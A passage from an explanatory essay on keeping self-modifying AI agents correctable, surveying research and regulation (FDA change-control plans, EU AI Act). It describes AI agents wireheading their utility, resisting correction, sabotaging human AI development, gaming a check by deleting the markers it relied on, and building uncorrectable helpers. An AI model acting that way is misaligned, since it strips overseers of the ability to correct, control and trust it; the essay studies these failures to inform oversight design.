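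$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, u(h_k)\right],$$

where $t$ is the present, $h_k$ is the history up to step $k$, $u$ scores that history between 0 and 1, and the discount factor $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The agents differ in which version's utility function they use for $u$ and which version's behaviour they expect.

In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. What it does depends on its type:

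- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. It uses the bug, because every future then scores the maximum, $1/(1-\gamma)$. It no longer needs to win, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score.
- An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but expects to go on behaving as it does now, whatever it modifies. It sees no difference between using the bug and leaving it alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
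- A realistic agent uses its current utility function and correctly predicts how the modified version would behave. It leaves the bug alone because a version satisfied with any move would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. They prove that every version such an agent turns itself into will also act optimally by the original function. The proof does not rule out the agent tampering with a chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Calling the ability harmless also assumes that the original function captured what people want.

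If the original function is wrong, the same foresight makes the system harder to correct. Suppose the database agent's utility function counts completed tasks and ignores lost files. The agent would complete 100 tasks with this function, or 90 with a corrected one that prevents it from losing files. Judged by the current function, the correction only reduces the number of completed tasks by ten. A realistic agent therefore has reason to resist it, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. A Gödel machine with this function would be no easier to correct, since it might prove that the correction lowers its utility.

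Making the agent learn its objective from people helps only if the learning serves a goal that stays fixed. Everitt and colleagues note that if the utility function changes as the agent learns, a realistic agent will modify itself to stop learning. The agent in the off-switch game avoids this problem because its goal is always to do what is best for the human, and it treats the human's decisions as evidence about what that is. But its designers may have made a mistake in how it interprets that evidence. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's "internal satisfaction" and is unsure what produces it. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

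### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

An agent with reason to protect its objective from its programmers may also have reason to protect that objective from its own successor. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would therefore not do so until they could ensure that the improved version shared their goals. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.

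Salib illustrates this with a hypothetical AI trained to make paper clips. During training it earned rewards for bending metal, and bending metal became its goal. If it trains a more capable successor on the same reward, the successor may discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to pursue casting instead. People who want paper clips would call this an improvement, but to the original AI the successor is a competitor for metal. Reusing the reward function doesn't guarantee the same goal, because what a system learns to pursue can differ from what it was rewarded for. In an experiment Salib cites, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys. In an environment with more keys than it needed, it collected all of them before opening the last chest.

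The argument also depends on the order in which abilities appear. Salib expects an AI to be able to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor first, then to improve itself, and only later to align the result. He notes that most people can understand the danger, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it.

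Salib himself raises several ways this could fail:

- An AI that solved alignment could safely improve itself, though he thinks people would probably have solved alignment already if it were that easy.
- People could use tool-like systems with no model of their own goals to improve AI.
- Competition could push AIs into improving themselves even if each would rather not, although he thinks they might cooperate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code.
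- People could simply build more capable systems themselves.

The coding agents described earlier don't settle the matter, because they rewrite their scaffolds by following a procedure people designed, which makes them closer to the tools he sets aside. He also concedes that the problem is clearest when an AI retrains itself or trains a successor. An agent that only gives itself a better file viewer has less reason to guard against changes to its goals.

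Even if Salib is right, an AI that refuses to improve itself is not necessarily under control. It refuses in order to protect its present goals, which is also a reason to refuse correction. Salib suggests that such AIs might stop people from building better ones by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code, and that this might save humanity from superintelligence. Such sabotage would be a serious failure of corrigibility under Soares and colleagues' conditions.

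### Losing the capacity to learn

A system with no incentive to resist may still be impossible to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call a self-modifying system teachable if it can still take in new human information after any sequence of modifications that its controls permit. That information includes corrections, revised constraints and new goals, and it must change how the system behaves in general. They divide the learner into five parts, each of which a modification can change:

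- $\mathcal{H}$ is the hypothesis space, which contains everything the system can represent. If the database agent stops distinguishing originals from copies to save memory, it can't learn a rule about originals.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the update algorithm, which determines how strongly new evidence changes the system.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is the part that decides which modifications to accept. It might come to reject any that would make the system easier to correct.
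- $\mathcal{S}$ is the system's stored state, including its memories and logs.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward or utility interface, which determines what the system treats as success.

Wang and colleagues argue that most safety work acts on $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{S}$, and that a system free to rewrite the other three can make this work ineffective. For example, a learner might respond to both task rewards and human corrections, but gradually give the corrections less weight. If each of 20 modifications cuts that weight by 10%, about 12% remains, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. No single modification would look alarming, and the system might keep improving at its tasks as the weight falls.

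A modification that improves a system's performance now can make it harder for the system to learn later, a conflict called the utility-learning tension. For example, a system flexible enough to memorise ten corrections can satisfy all ten as special cases without learning the rule behind them. In one analysis of this tension, general guarantees of learning survive only if the models the system can turn itself into stay within a fixed limit on capacity. A system may still learn without such a guarantee, as large neural networks can often memorise their training data and still generalise well.

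Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial classification task. One learner stopped training when it reached a fixed budget of 2.40 units of "step mass", a measure of total updating, while the other continued to 5.76. They then gave both the same limited correction and measured how much each improved on held-out examples.

| Measure | Stopped at the budget | Continued past it |
|---|---|---|
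| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Accuracy on shifted data | 0.369 ± 0.058 | 0.370 ± 0.053 |
| Generalisation gap (test loss minus training loss) | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |

Accuracy barely changed, while the generalisation gap nearly doubled and the correction helped slightly less. Wang and colleagues predicted this pattern, but the evidence is weak because the error ranges overlap for both the gap and the gain from correction. Ordinary overfitting could also explain the wider gap, since the second learner simply trained for longer. Neither learner modified its own learning procedure. Wang and colleagues present the experiment as a toy illustration and find firmer support in research on "loss of plasticity", which shows that deep neural networks can become worse at learning from new experience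 as training continues.

Wang and colleagues' most practical proposal is to test how well a system responds to correction before accepting a modification. The engineer could take a copy of each new version, teach it that it must keep any file involved in a lawsuit, and check whether it then keeps such files in folders it has never seen. She would reject a version that learned much less from this than its predecessor did, even if it completed more tasks. They also suggest reserving some of a model's capacity for corrections, and note that any such check must be outside the system's control.

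These tests would cover only some corrections and some sequences of modifications, but the definition requires a system to remain teachable after every permitted sequence. A highly teachable system would also learn readily from bad corrections, so teachability is valuable only if the right people do the teaching.

If an agent modifies only its scaffold, an engineer can edit the scaffold directly when the agent stops learning from feedback. Engineers have no equally precise way to repair a model's weights.

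### When the correct version exists but does not run

A correction can also fail after someone has written it. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, had language models repeatedly rewrite small programs that must act only with permission. The models themselves stayed fixed. In each generation, a model wrote two revisions, tests determined which programs were acceptable, and a rule chose which one to run. The researchers recorded each program's effects independently, so that a program couldn't pass by refusing every request.

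One modified program, for example, saved time by storing each user's permission and checking it again only when the user's access token changed. It passed every test, but the service later introduced delegated permission, which someone higher up could revoke without changing the token. The modified program kept acting for users who had lost their permission, while the slower original, which checked every time, remained correct.

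The researchers introduced changes of this kind after four generations in 72 separate histories, 24 for each of three models. Twenty-two of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail at permitted work instead, while Qwen3 Coder's remained correct. When a model kept editing the program in use and had up-to-date tests, it promptly repaired the unsafe programs. The failures therefore did not occur because the models resisted correction or were unable to produce one.

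Even so, some failures persisted because of how the system chose which program to run. In another 48 histories, Zhang and colleagues used parts of existing self-improvement software, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. Programs kept the scores they had earned before the permission rules changed, so a fast but unsafe program could still outrank a correct one. In 22 of the 48 histories, the system still selected an unsafe program after 100 rounds, although all 22 archives contained a correct one. In a 60-round comparison, updating the scores made all 48 selected programs correct on the original tests. On independently written tests, 3 of the 48 were still unsafe, compared with 25 with the old scores.

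A failure can also persist when the tests detect it. Some systems keep the current program if every candidate replacement fails, even if the current program has failed too. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. All candidates failed in 6 cases for GPT and 8 for Sonnet. Keeping the current program left all 14 unsafe, whereas returning to the original program made all 14 safe. Both results follow from the rules, since the original was known to be correct, but the experiment shows that even capable models sometimes produce no candidate that passes.

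Which program the model tries to repair also matters. Three other models worked on the same 42 faulty programs for six generations. When they edited the current program, 14 of the 42 remained unsafe, but when they started again from the original, only 1 did. The difference varied between models. Most of the remaining failures came from Qwen3 Coder, and far fewer from GPT and Sonnet, so the choice of starting point may matter less as models improve.

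The results suggest that an engineer at the database company who restored the last approved version without retesting it would often restore a faulty one. When the permission rules changed, the most recent program to have passed the old tests was unsafe in 20 of the 72 histories and wrong in some other way in another 15. In a separate study of 288 sets of runs, systems that fully tested every version, or rolled back only to versions that passed current tests, finished with correct programs. They also cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of testing.

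These were small tasks with a correct original program and tests that the researchers assumed to be reliable, and many companies have neither. In one case, a change to the rules made every stored program invalid, so there was no safe version to restore. The system had to stop running the program until a model wrote one that passed.

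## Whether goals and tests must stay beyond the system's reach

In the permission experiments, the researchers supplied up-to-date tests that let the models repair the unsafe programs. Suppose instead that the database agent could edit its own tests. The engineer adds a test that fails any version that deletes a file without asking. Version 30 removes the test because its descendants will then score higher. Every later version passes, even if it deletes files without asking, and the engineer sees only a rising score.

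People can judge a modification only by some standard, which creates a problem when the modification changes that standard. If they use the old tests to evaluate the new ones, their judgement still depends on the old tests. If they use another standard, that standard needs examining too. Koch calls this problem the evaluative lock and concludes that any guarantee about self-modification holds only relative to a context that stays stable during the judgement.

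According to Koch, a criterion has to stay fixed during one evaluation but may change in the next, so logic does not require any part of a system to be permanent. Human control requires more, because a criterion could stay fixed during each of a hundred evaluations and still change a great deal over the series with no person involved. People could prevent that drift with a criterion that they can change and the system can't.

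### Meta-values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, argues that some constraints should be permanent. He starts from the fact that an adaptive system can lose the values its designers gave it. A system "disembodies" a value if it originally served that value but has adapted so that it no longer does in normal circumstances. The database agent, for example, protected customers' files in version 0 but no longer did so in version 12.

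Van de Poel distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences. Designers may be careless, they may lack knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome may depend on later events and choices. Designing a system for human values at the start mainly prevents carelessness. It can't determine how the system will change as it interacts with its surroundings.

Some researchers would therefore build moral reasoning into the system so that it keeps its own development within bounds. Van de Poel objects that nobody is close to building this capacity, and that if AI needed it, there would be good reason for a moratorium. He also expects the added complexity to produce more surprises.

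His alternative is to apply meaningful human control to the system's evolution as well as its design. This requires what he calls meta-values, which constrain how a system may change:

- Reversibility means that people can return the system to an earlier stage, for instance because it stores versions of itself.
- Adaptability means that the system remains open to adjustment.
- Transparency means that people can find out how and why the system evolved as it did.
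- Accountability means that someone answers for that evolution.

Van de Poel wants designers to build these in as hard constraints, so that the system cannot lose them as it evolves. He would not fix substantive values such as fairness or avoiding harm in the same way, because what counts as fair or harmful depends on context and may change. The database company might now think it prudent to keep deleted files for 30 days, and later decide that keeping personal files that long invades customers' privacy. The need to be able to undo a bad modification is much less likely to change.

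Engineers can build some of this already. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that records an agent's rules and behaviours in the same log as its actions, so each self-modification becomes an entry in the log. People can replay a run as it was before the modification, or split it at that point, apply the modification to one branch, and compare the results. The paper presents this as a capability of the design but does not test a self-improving agent. Accountability is harder to build in, since a program can record who approved a modification but can't make that person answer for it.

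### Open to people but closed to the system

Van de Poel's proposal makes meta-values permanent and substantive values revisable, which leaves a gap. The rule that the agent must ask before deleting files is substantive, so it should be open to revision. But if the agent itself may revise the rule, reversibility helps only after the files are gone.

Van de Poel also distinguishes technical indeterminacy from human indeterminacy. Technical indeterminacy is the part of a system's future that depends on the system itself, such as how a learning algorithm develops. Human indeterminacy is the extent to which people can deliberately intervene. Engineers often try to reduce human indeterminacy. A chainsaw, for example, has a lock-out switch that forces the user to keep both hands on the saw, and van de Poel thinks the gain in safety is worth the lost freedom.

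With AI, he generally wants to preserve human indeterminacy. It lets people respond to surprises and lets users set priorities that differ from the designers', and without it nobody could intervene. It also makes misuse easier. He replies that designers should decide case by case how much openness to allow, and that some misuse may be worth accepting.

On this view, a lock on the tests should stop the agent from changing them but still let the managers do so. If the company put its tests in hardware that nobody could alter, version 30 could not remove them, but the company would be stuck with the timed tests that caused the trouble. Van de Poel would make meta-values immutable because a system might otherwise lose them as it evolves. That is a reason to stop the system from changing them, but not to stop people from doing so.

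### Who guards the gate

Wang and colleagues propose a teachability check that modifications must pass, and they point out that it offers no protection if it is part of the code that the system can edit. A system that gains by loosening the check could loosen it, and adding another rule to the same code would not help, because the system could edit that rule too.

They would therefore put the gate outside the system or protect it another way, for example through hardware constraints, external approval or monitors that the system can't alter. They concede that each option has limits. Zhang and colleagues, who built the Darwin Gödel Machine, also suggest exploring an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate and halt the rest.

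*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a working research agent that edits its own scaffold while a protected program, the kernel, grades its work. The kernel rejects any modification that changes even one byte of the kernel's files, and it gives the agent no access to the grading code, the hidden test data or any credentials. If a modification raises the score by a suspiciously large amount, the kernel holds it for review. The agent may propose new evaluators, but they take effect only after a person approves them, unless the operator has switched on an autonomous mode.

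*L3M* (2026) applies the same idea to software that comes with mathematical proofs. An agent that can edit the whole project could make a proof easier by weakening the theorem or adding an assumption. Someone other than the agent therefore has to hold the specification and the evaluation criteria, and check each candidate, including the assumptions behind its proofs, against them.

The kernel may contain mistakes too, so somebody has to be able to change it, which raises the question of who oversees that person. This is an ordinary problem for institutions, which can question people and replace them, but they have no such remedy for a gate that the system can rewrite.

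An automatic gate will make mistakes even if it is well protected. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in the general case, no gate that always reaches a decision can guarantee both that it never accepts a modification that isn't an improvement and that it never misses an available improvement. Both guarantees become possible if the gate considers a limited number of candidates and simulates each for a limited time, but it then can't detect a fault that appears only after the simulation ends.

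### A perfect score for the wrong reason

Even if a system can't edit a test, it can pass the test without doing what the test is for. This happened when Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to fix a fault in its language model. When the model's input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out an imaginary use of a tool instead of using the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, although none had run.

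To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the record whenever it used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. An agent could score up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations. If there were none, it could score up to 1 more point for using tools in every call to the model. Each agent's score was its average over three coding tasks.

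Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as removing imaginary tool use from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had stopped recording the markers that the check looked for. The researchers had told the agent not to change the markers and had hidden the checking code from it. Such gaming was more frequent when they left the code visible. They concluded that the case fits Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and that optimising a number often leads to undesirable results.

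The agent changed the part of its own code that supplied the check with evidence, without changing the check itself, so protecting the check was not enough. An instruction was not enough either, so designs that rely on one may fail too. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, for instance, the prompt for a modification includes an instruction not to modify tests or evaluation infrastructure. An agent may well obey, but its designers need some other way to find out if it doesn't.

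Designers can respond by keeping the evidence out of reach as well. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) recommends keeping grading scripts, tests and logs outside the agent's environment, with the scripts and tests read-only and the logs append-only. The kernel in *Infinity Machine* never relies on an agent's report of what it ran. If a separate program had counted the real tool calls, removing the markers would not have worked. But these protections do not help when the test itself is poor. In *Infinity Machine*, two of the operator's checks were exploitable for a full iteration before anyone fixed them, and the paper treats such mistakes as the main remaining risk.

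A score can also mislead when no agent has found a trick. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) notes that choosing modifications on limited evidence can itself overfit, which means fitting accidents of the test instead of the ability it measures. Suppose 200 versions are equally good and each would solve 40% of all possible tasks. On a test of 50 tasks, the standard deviation of a version's score is

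$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50}} \approx 0.07,$$

and the best of the 200 will typically score about 59% by luck. To find out how good that version really is, the engineer needs fresh tasks that played no part in choosing it.

So protecting a test doesn't ensure that the agent serves the test's purpose, but it does prevent the agent from undoing a fix when people discover a gap. In the marker case, anyone who read the two modifications could have seen the problem, but no one could have seen it from the score alone.

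### When the fixed values are wrong

A permanent rule may contain a mistake, and even a good rule can become outdated. Wang and colleagues accept that hard constraints are often the best immediate defence because they limit what a system can do now. But blocking some actions does not ensure that people can teach the system a new rule when laws or goals change.

Van de Poel proposes fixing only the meta-values, but these can become outdated too. Suppose a court orders the database company to erase everything it holds about a customer, and some stored versions of the agent contain that customer's data in their memory. A permanent rule that no one may delete a stored version would force the company to disobey the court. The company must be able to make an exception, but the agent must still be unable to delete its own history.

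If people can change the criterion, they may change it badly, perhaps on the system's advice. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when agents modify their evaluators, reported gains may reflect changed tests instead of better behaviour. It proposes that people judge a set of frozen candidates with both the old and the new evaluator, and compare the results with a protected reference.

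For example, the company could run both sets of tests on 40 stored versions of its agent. Suppose 30 versions pass the old tests and 28 pass the new ones, with four passing only the old tests and two passing only the new. The engineer then needs to examine only those six versions. She could check them against a hand-compiled list of files that customers needed. If the four that passed only the old tests had all deleted files on the list, the new tests are probably better. The comparison can't reveal a fault that both sets of tests miss, so it makes changing the criterion safer but doesn't prove that the new criterion is right.

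### What the system builds outside the core

An uneditable core restricts only the system that contains it. If version 20 of a system starts helper programs without the core, those programs can do things that the core prevents version 20 from doing.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent that runs a car factory and can build a second assembly line controlled by a sub-agent. The agent can choose a sub-agent that stops when it sends a signal or one that can't be stopped, and both cost the same. An agent whose only goal is to make more cars has no reason to prefer the one that can be stopped. The paper proposes a design that makes the agent avoid building the unstoppable kind, but this design also gives the agent a weak incentive to lobby people.

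Another reply is to make the agent prefer successors that people can correct. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) does this with a reward of the form

$$R(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{I}(i = 1).$$

Here $s$ is the current state, and each action has a form $a_0$ that rejects updates from people and a form $a_1$ that accepts them. $Q(s, a_0)$ is the value of the action if the agent rejects updates, and $\delta$ is a bonus that the agent gets only for accepting them. If an action is worth 10 when the agent rejects updates, it is worth $10 + \delta$ when the agent accepts them, so the agent accepts. $Q$ also includes a penalty for creating agents that people can't correct, or agents whose own creations people can't correct. Unlike the agent that was indifferent to its shutdown button, this one has a reason to build correctable successors. It also performs just as well as before if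 nobody requests an update.

The method assumes that designers know in advance which actions create uncorrectable agents. For the database agent, starting an altered copy of itself would clearly count. A nightly script might have the same effect, as might a note in memory that tells later versions to skip a check. A rule that is not itself an agent can also last as long as one. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* reports that poisoning even a few training tasks can cause a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disable security checks on later, harmless tasks.

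*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also extends a guarantee to agents that create other agents. The design keeps five objectives separate and gives them weights so far apart that a lower one can't outweigh a higher one. The task ranks last, below deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact. Even if the agent has learned these objectives imperfectly, the probability that it violates one stays within a known bound. The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that an adversary has modified. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether such an agent will ever violate corrigibility, although people can certify its safety over a limited period.

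Designers can also control what leaves the system, so they don't have to classify everything it makes. *Infinity Machine* runs the agent's programs in fresh containers with no network access by default, and once an agent reaches its spending limit, its run ends at the next call to the model. The database agent couldn't do its job if it were isolated this way, because it has to change customers' files. But the company could pass all the agent's actions through a narrow interface that refuses to install or schedule new programs. The company would lose some useful helper programs, but it would know what is running.

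### Whether an AI could change its final goal

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and many others who write about the long-term future of AI think that a rational agent would never change its final goal. Such an agent would judge the change by its present goal, as the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues studied does. If they are right, a badly chosen goal could be disastrous, as in Bostrom's story of an AI that converts the universe into paper clips, but a well-chosen goal would keep the AI on humanity's side indefinitely.

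Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, disputes the standard view. He argues that an AI with a general understanding of the world could be fully autonomous, meaning that it chooses its own goal. He does not claim that anyone can build such an AI today.

Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding of its goal may change as it learns, because it understands the goal in terms of what it believes about the world. He takes up a question from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether an object shaped like a paper clip is still a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. An AI with the goal of making paper clips would stop well before it had used up the universe if it decided the answer was no. More precise wording would not fully solve the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. People today would struggle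 to carry out an instruction about phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would understand that a goal has force only because it serves some value, and would drop a goal that served no value it recognised. This argument is weaker, because a system could understand that a goal lacks a justification without being moved to drop it. A chess program could contain a complete account of why people play chess and still choose its moves only to win. Totschnig would say that a chess program is not a general intelligence, but he still needs to show that general intelligence brings this kind of motivation with it.

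Totschnig concludes that people need not fear the paper clip AI, but also can't keep a human-level AI under control by giving it the right goal. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) draws a practical conclusion from the possibility he describes. It distinguishes systems that pursue set objectives, systems that also adapt to their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives, and it opposes the last kind unless it has responsible human oversight. If Totschnig is right, developers can't comply just by giving a general AI a fixed objective. They would have to keep overseeing it or not build it.

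### New goals and new readings of old ones

Totschnig treats drastically reinterpreting a goal as, for all practical purposes, choosing a new one. Koch's fourth regime, in which the evaluation criterion itself changes, allows a finer distinction between changing the criterion and changing a rule used to pursue it. Suppose the database company accepts versions based on how many needed files they keep. If the agent starts counting only free disk space instead, it has changed the criterion. If it keeps the criterion but comes to believe that customers never need files older than a year, it has changed a rule.

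On Koch's account, revising a belief becomes a change of criterion if the belief serves as a standard for selecting other modifications. While people check the agent's work against their own list of needed files, its mistaken belief about old files lowers its score, and the process can correct the belief. If new versions are instead scored using the agent's own model of which files are needed, the same belief has become part of the criterion. Versions that share the mistake will then score higher, even though the stated goal hasn't changed.

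The fourth regime still has no clear artificial example, but a company could create one by accident. Many evaluations now use a language model as a judge, and a company that lets a self-modifying system retrain its judge could produce this regime. Wang and colleagues raise a similar problem for AI constitutions, the written principles that developers train a model to follow. A system might follow its constitution in familiar tests while its internal concepts change so much that the principles no longer apply properly to new cases.

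This gives some support to van de Poel's decision to fix reversibility and leave fairness open. An engineer can check reversibility fairly mechanically, by restoring an old version and seeing whether it runs, but checking fairness, or whether a customer needs a file, requires someone's judgement. If she leaves that judgement to a model, she should keep the model outside the agent's reach and test it regularly on cases that people have decided themselves.

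## Who has the authority to permit a modification

Even if the agent can't change its own tests, a person has to decide what the tests should be and whether a new version may go into service. At the database company, the engineer could claim the right to decide because she understands the agent best. Her manager could claim it because he runs the department, and a customer could claim it because the files are hers.

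### Ability, authority and responsibility

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, distinguish ability, authority and responsibility, following Flemisch and colleagues. Ability is having the skill and resources, such as time and tools, to see what is happening, decide and act. Authority is what a person's role or the system's design permits them to control. Responsibility means having to answer for the result. A machine can have ability and authority in this sense, but only humans can have responsibility.

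Nobody should have authority over more than they are able to control, or responsibility for more than they have authority over. Let $B$ be the set of modifications that a person is able to judge and block, $A$ the set they may decide on, and $R$ the set they answer for. The rule is then

$$R \subseteq A \subseteq B.$$

Suppose company policy requires an engineer to approve every modification, but the update process installs each new version at midnight whether or not she has signed. She is held responsible for modifications she can't stop, which makes her the kind of scapegoat that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn against. The company could hold each version back until she signs, but she would also need time to review it. If 40 versions arrive each week and a proper review takes two hours, she can review only 20 of them in a 40-hour week and would be signing the other 20 without a proper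 review.

Someone can also keep formal authority while gradually losing the ability to use it well. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over hiring but signs off on an AI system's recommendations without assessing the candidates himself.

A technician at the hosting company can block any version of the agent by cutting off the server, but his contract gives him no say in what the agent becomes. The rule permits this, since ability may exceed authority. If he refuses to run version 13 because he dislikes it, he oversteps his role, even if he is right about it. But if he sees the agent erasing the wrong files at 3 a.m., he shouldn't have to wait for the engineer to wake up. The company can give him authority to pause the agent without letting him choose the next version.

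The right to decide on a modification also differs from the right to change who decides. The engineer may be entitled to approve new versions herself but not to let the agent approve them. If she is allowed to approve only changes to how the agent displays files, she can't authorize the agent to approve changes to how it deletes them. If the company lets the agent approve some of its own modifications, whoever granted that authority is still accountable for the results.

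Matching responsibility to ability and authority is one of four properties that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, to help engineers apply the tracking and tracing conditions. The other three also apply to modifications:

- People define explicitly where the system may operate, with moral limits as well as technical ones. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, but ought not to. Similarly, the agent may be able to remove a confirmation step, but the company can put that change out of bounds.
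- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge of what. This fails if customers still believe that version 12 asks before it deletes.
- Explicit links connect the system's actions to human decisions. Anyone who makes a decision with moral implications is aware of their responsibility at the time, and anyone who starts from an outcome, such as a lost file, can readily find the decisions behind it.

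Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that requiring these links may be stricter than the original tracing condition. The links are harder to provide for a self-modifying agent. The lost file may result from 30 modifications that nobody approved individually, in which case the only human decision on record is the one to let the process run.

### Approving a kind of modification in advance

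Few companies will want a person to approve every modification separately. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes three policies that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose for autonomous weapons. People can set limits within which the system acts alone, control every critical event, or monitor the system constantly and intervene when necessary. Approving a kind of modification in advance is a way of setting limits.

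Approving a kind of change in advance can amount to control over each instance. An employer who lets her staff spend up to $50 on stationery controls that spending without seeing each purchase, because she knows and accepts the worst that one purchase can do. Approving any change to the agent's screen colours is similar. But a manager who approves any change that raises the test score doesn't know how bad such a change could be, and version 12 was one such change. So advance approval seems to give control over an instance only if the approver understood what the kind includes and could accept even its worst members. Someone other than the agent must also check that the instance belongs to the approved kind.

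Small permitted changes can add up. Suppose the agent correctly recognises 95% of the files that customers need, and the company allows any update that lowers this figure by at most one percentage point. If $s_n$ is the figure for version $n$, the company could compare each version with the one before it or with the version it originally approved:

$$s_n \ge s_{n-1} - 0.01 \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_n \ge s_0 - 0.01.$$

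Twenty permitted updates could lower the figure to 75% under the left-hand rule, but under the right-hand rule it can never fall below 94%, however many updates the agent makes.

Permitted changes can also combine. If an agent may make or leave out each of ten independent changes, it can produce $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different versions. Someone who examined the changes one at a time has examined very few of those versions.

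### Changing a medical device under an approved plan

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that follow a "predetermined change control plan", which the FDA reviews and authorises together with the device.

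The current guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan has three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and installing them;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the guidance covers labelling, quality systems and the modifications that still require a new submission.

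The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications, each linked to a performance test with acceptance criteria set in advance. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on new data from the same patient population, let the device accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a patient group for which it previously had too little data. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer should state on the label that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

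A plan can include modifications that software makes automatically, with no human step. The FDA considers these more complex and suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them. Such a plan comes close to a licence for self-modification, but the FDA keeps authority over it, and neither the manufacturer nor the software may widen it alone. Changing the plan generally requires a new submission to the FDA, and a significant modification that departs from the plan probably does too. The FDA can respond to departures with legal action, including seizure of the device.

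The FDA does not intend to re-review modifications that followed the plan, but it wants a summary of them in any later submission. Many new devices reach the market because the FDA finds them substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a plan, the law requires the comparison to use the version the FDA authorised before any changes were made under that plan. A later version can be used only after the FDA has cleared it separately.

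Devices built on generative AI fit this scheme less well. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper seeking input on how to regulate them (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) explains that these devices may evolve through changes to their model, prompts, guardrails or other parts, which can make their intended use harder to confine. The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before these devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

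Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach under consideration in the US that would evaluate these devices somewhat as hospitals evaluate clinicians. The manufacturer would first test the device's clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication, then show that it works in real or realistic conditions. The regulator would approve the device itself instead of a list of changes to it. This works for doctors partly because a doctor who passes her exams is recognisably the same doctor a year later. A device that rewrites itself might change so much that its original evaluation no longer applied, and monitoring would have to detect when that happened.

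An outside supplier may also be able to change the device, because many of these products run on a supplier's general-purpose model. By updating that model, the supplier can alter a medical device without having any authority over medical devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the supplier's model as well as their own. The FDA's discussion paper is neither guidance nor policy, so for now it changes nobody's duties.

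### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) places most of its duties on systems with "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. Article 3(23) defines when a later change is a "substantial modification". Two things must be true:

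- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
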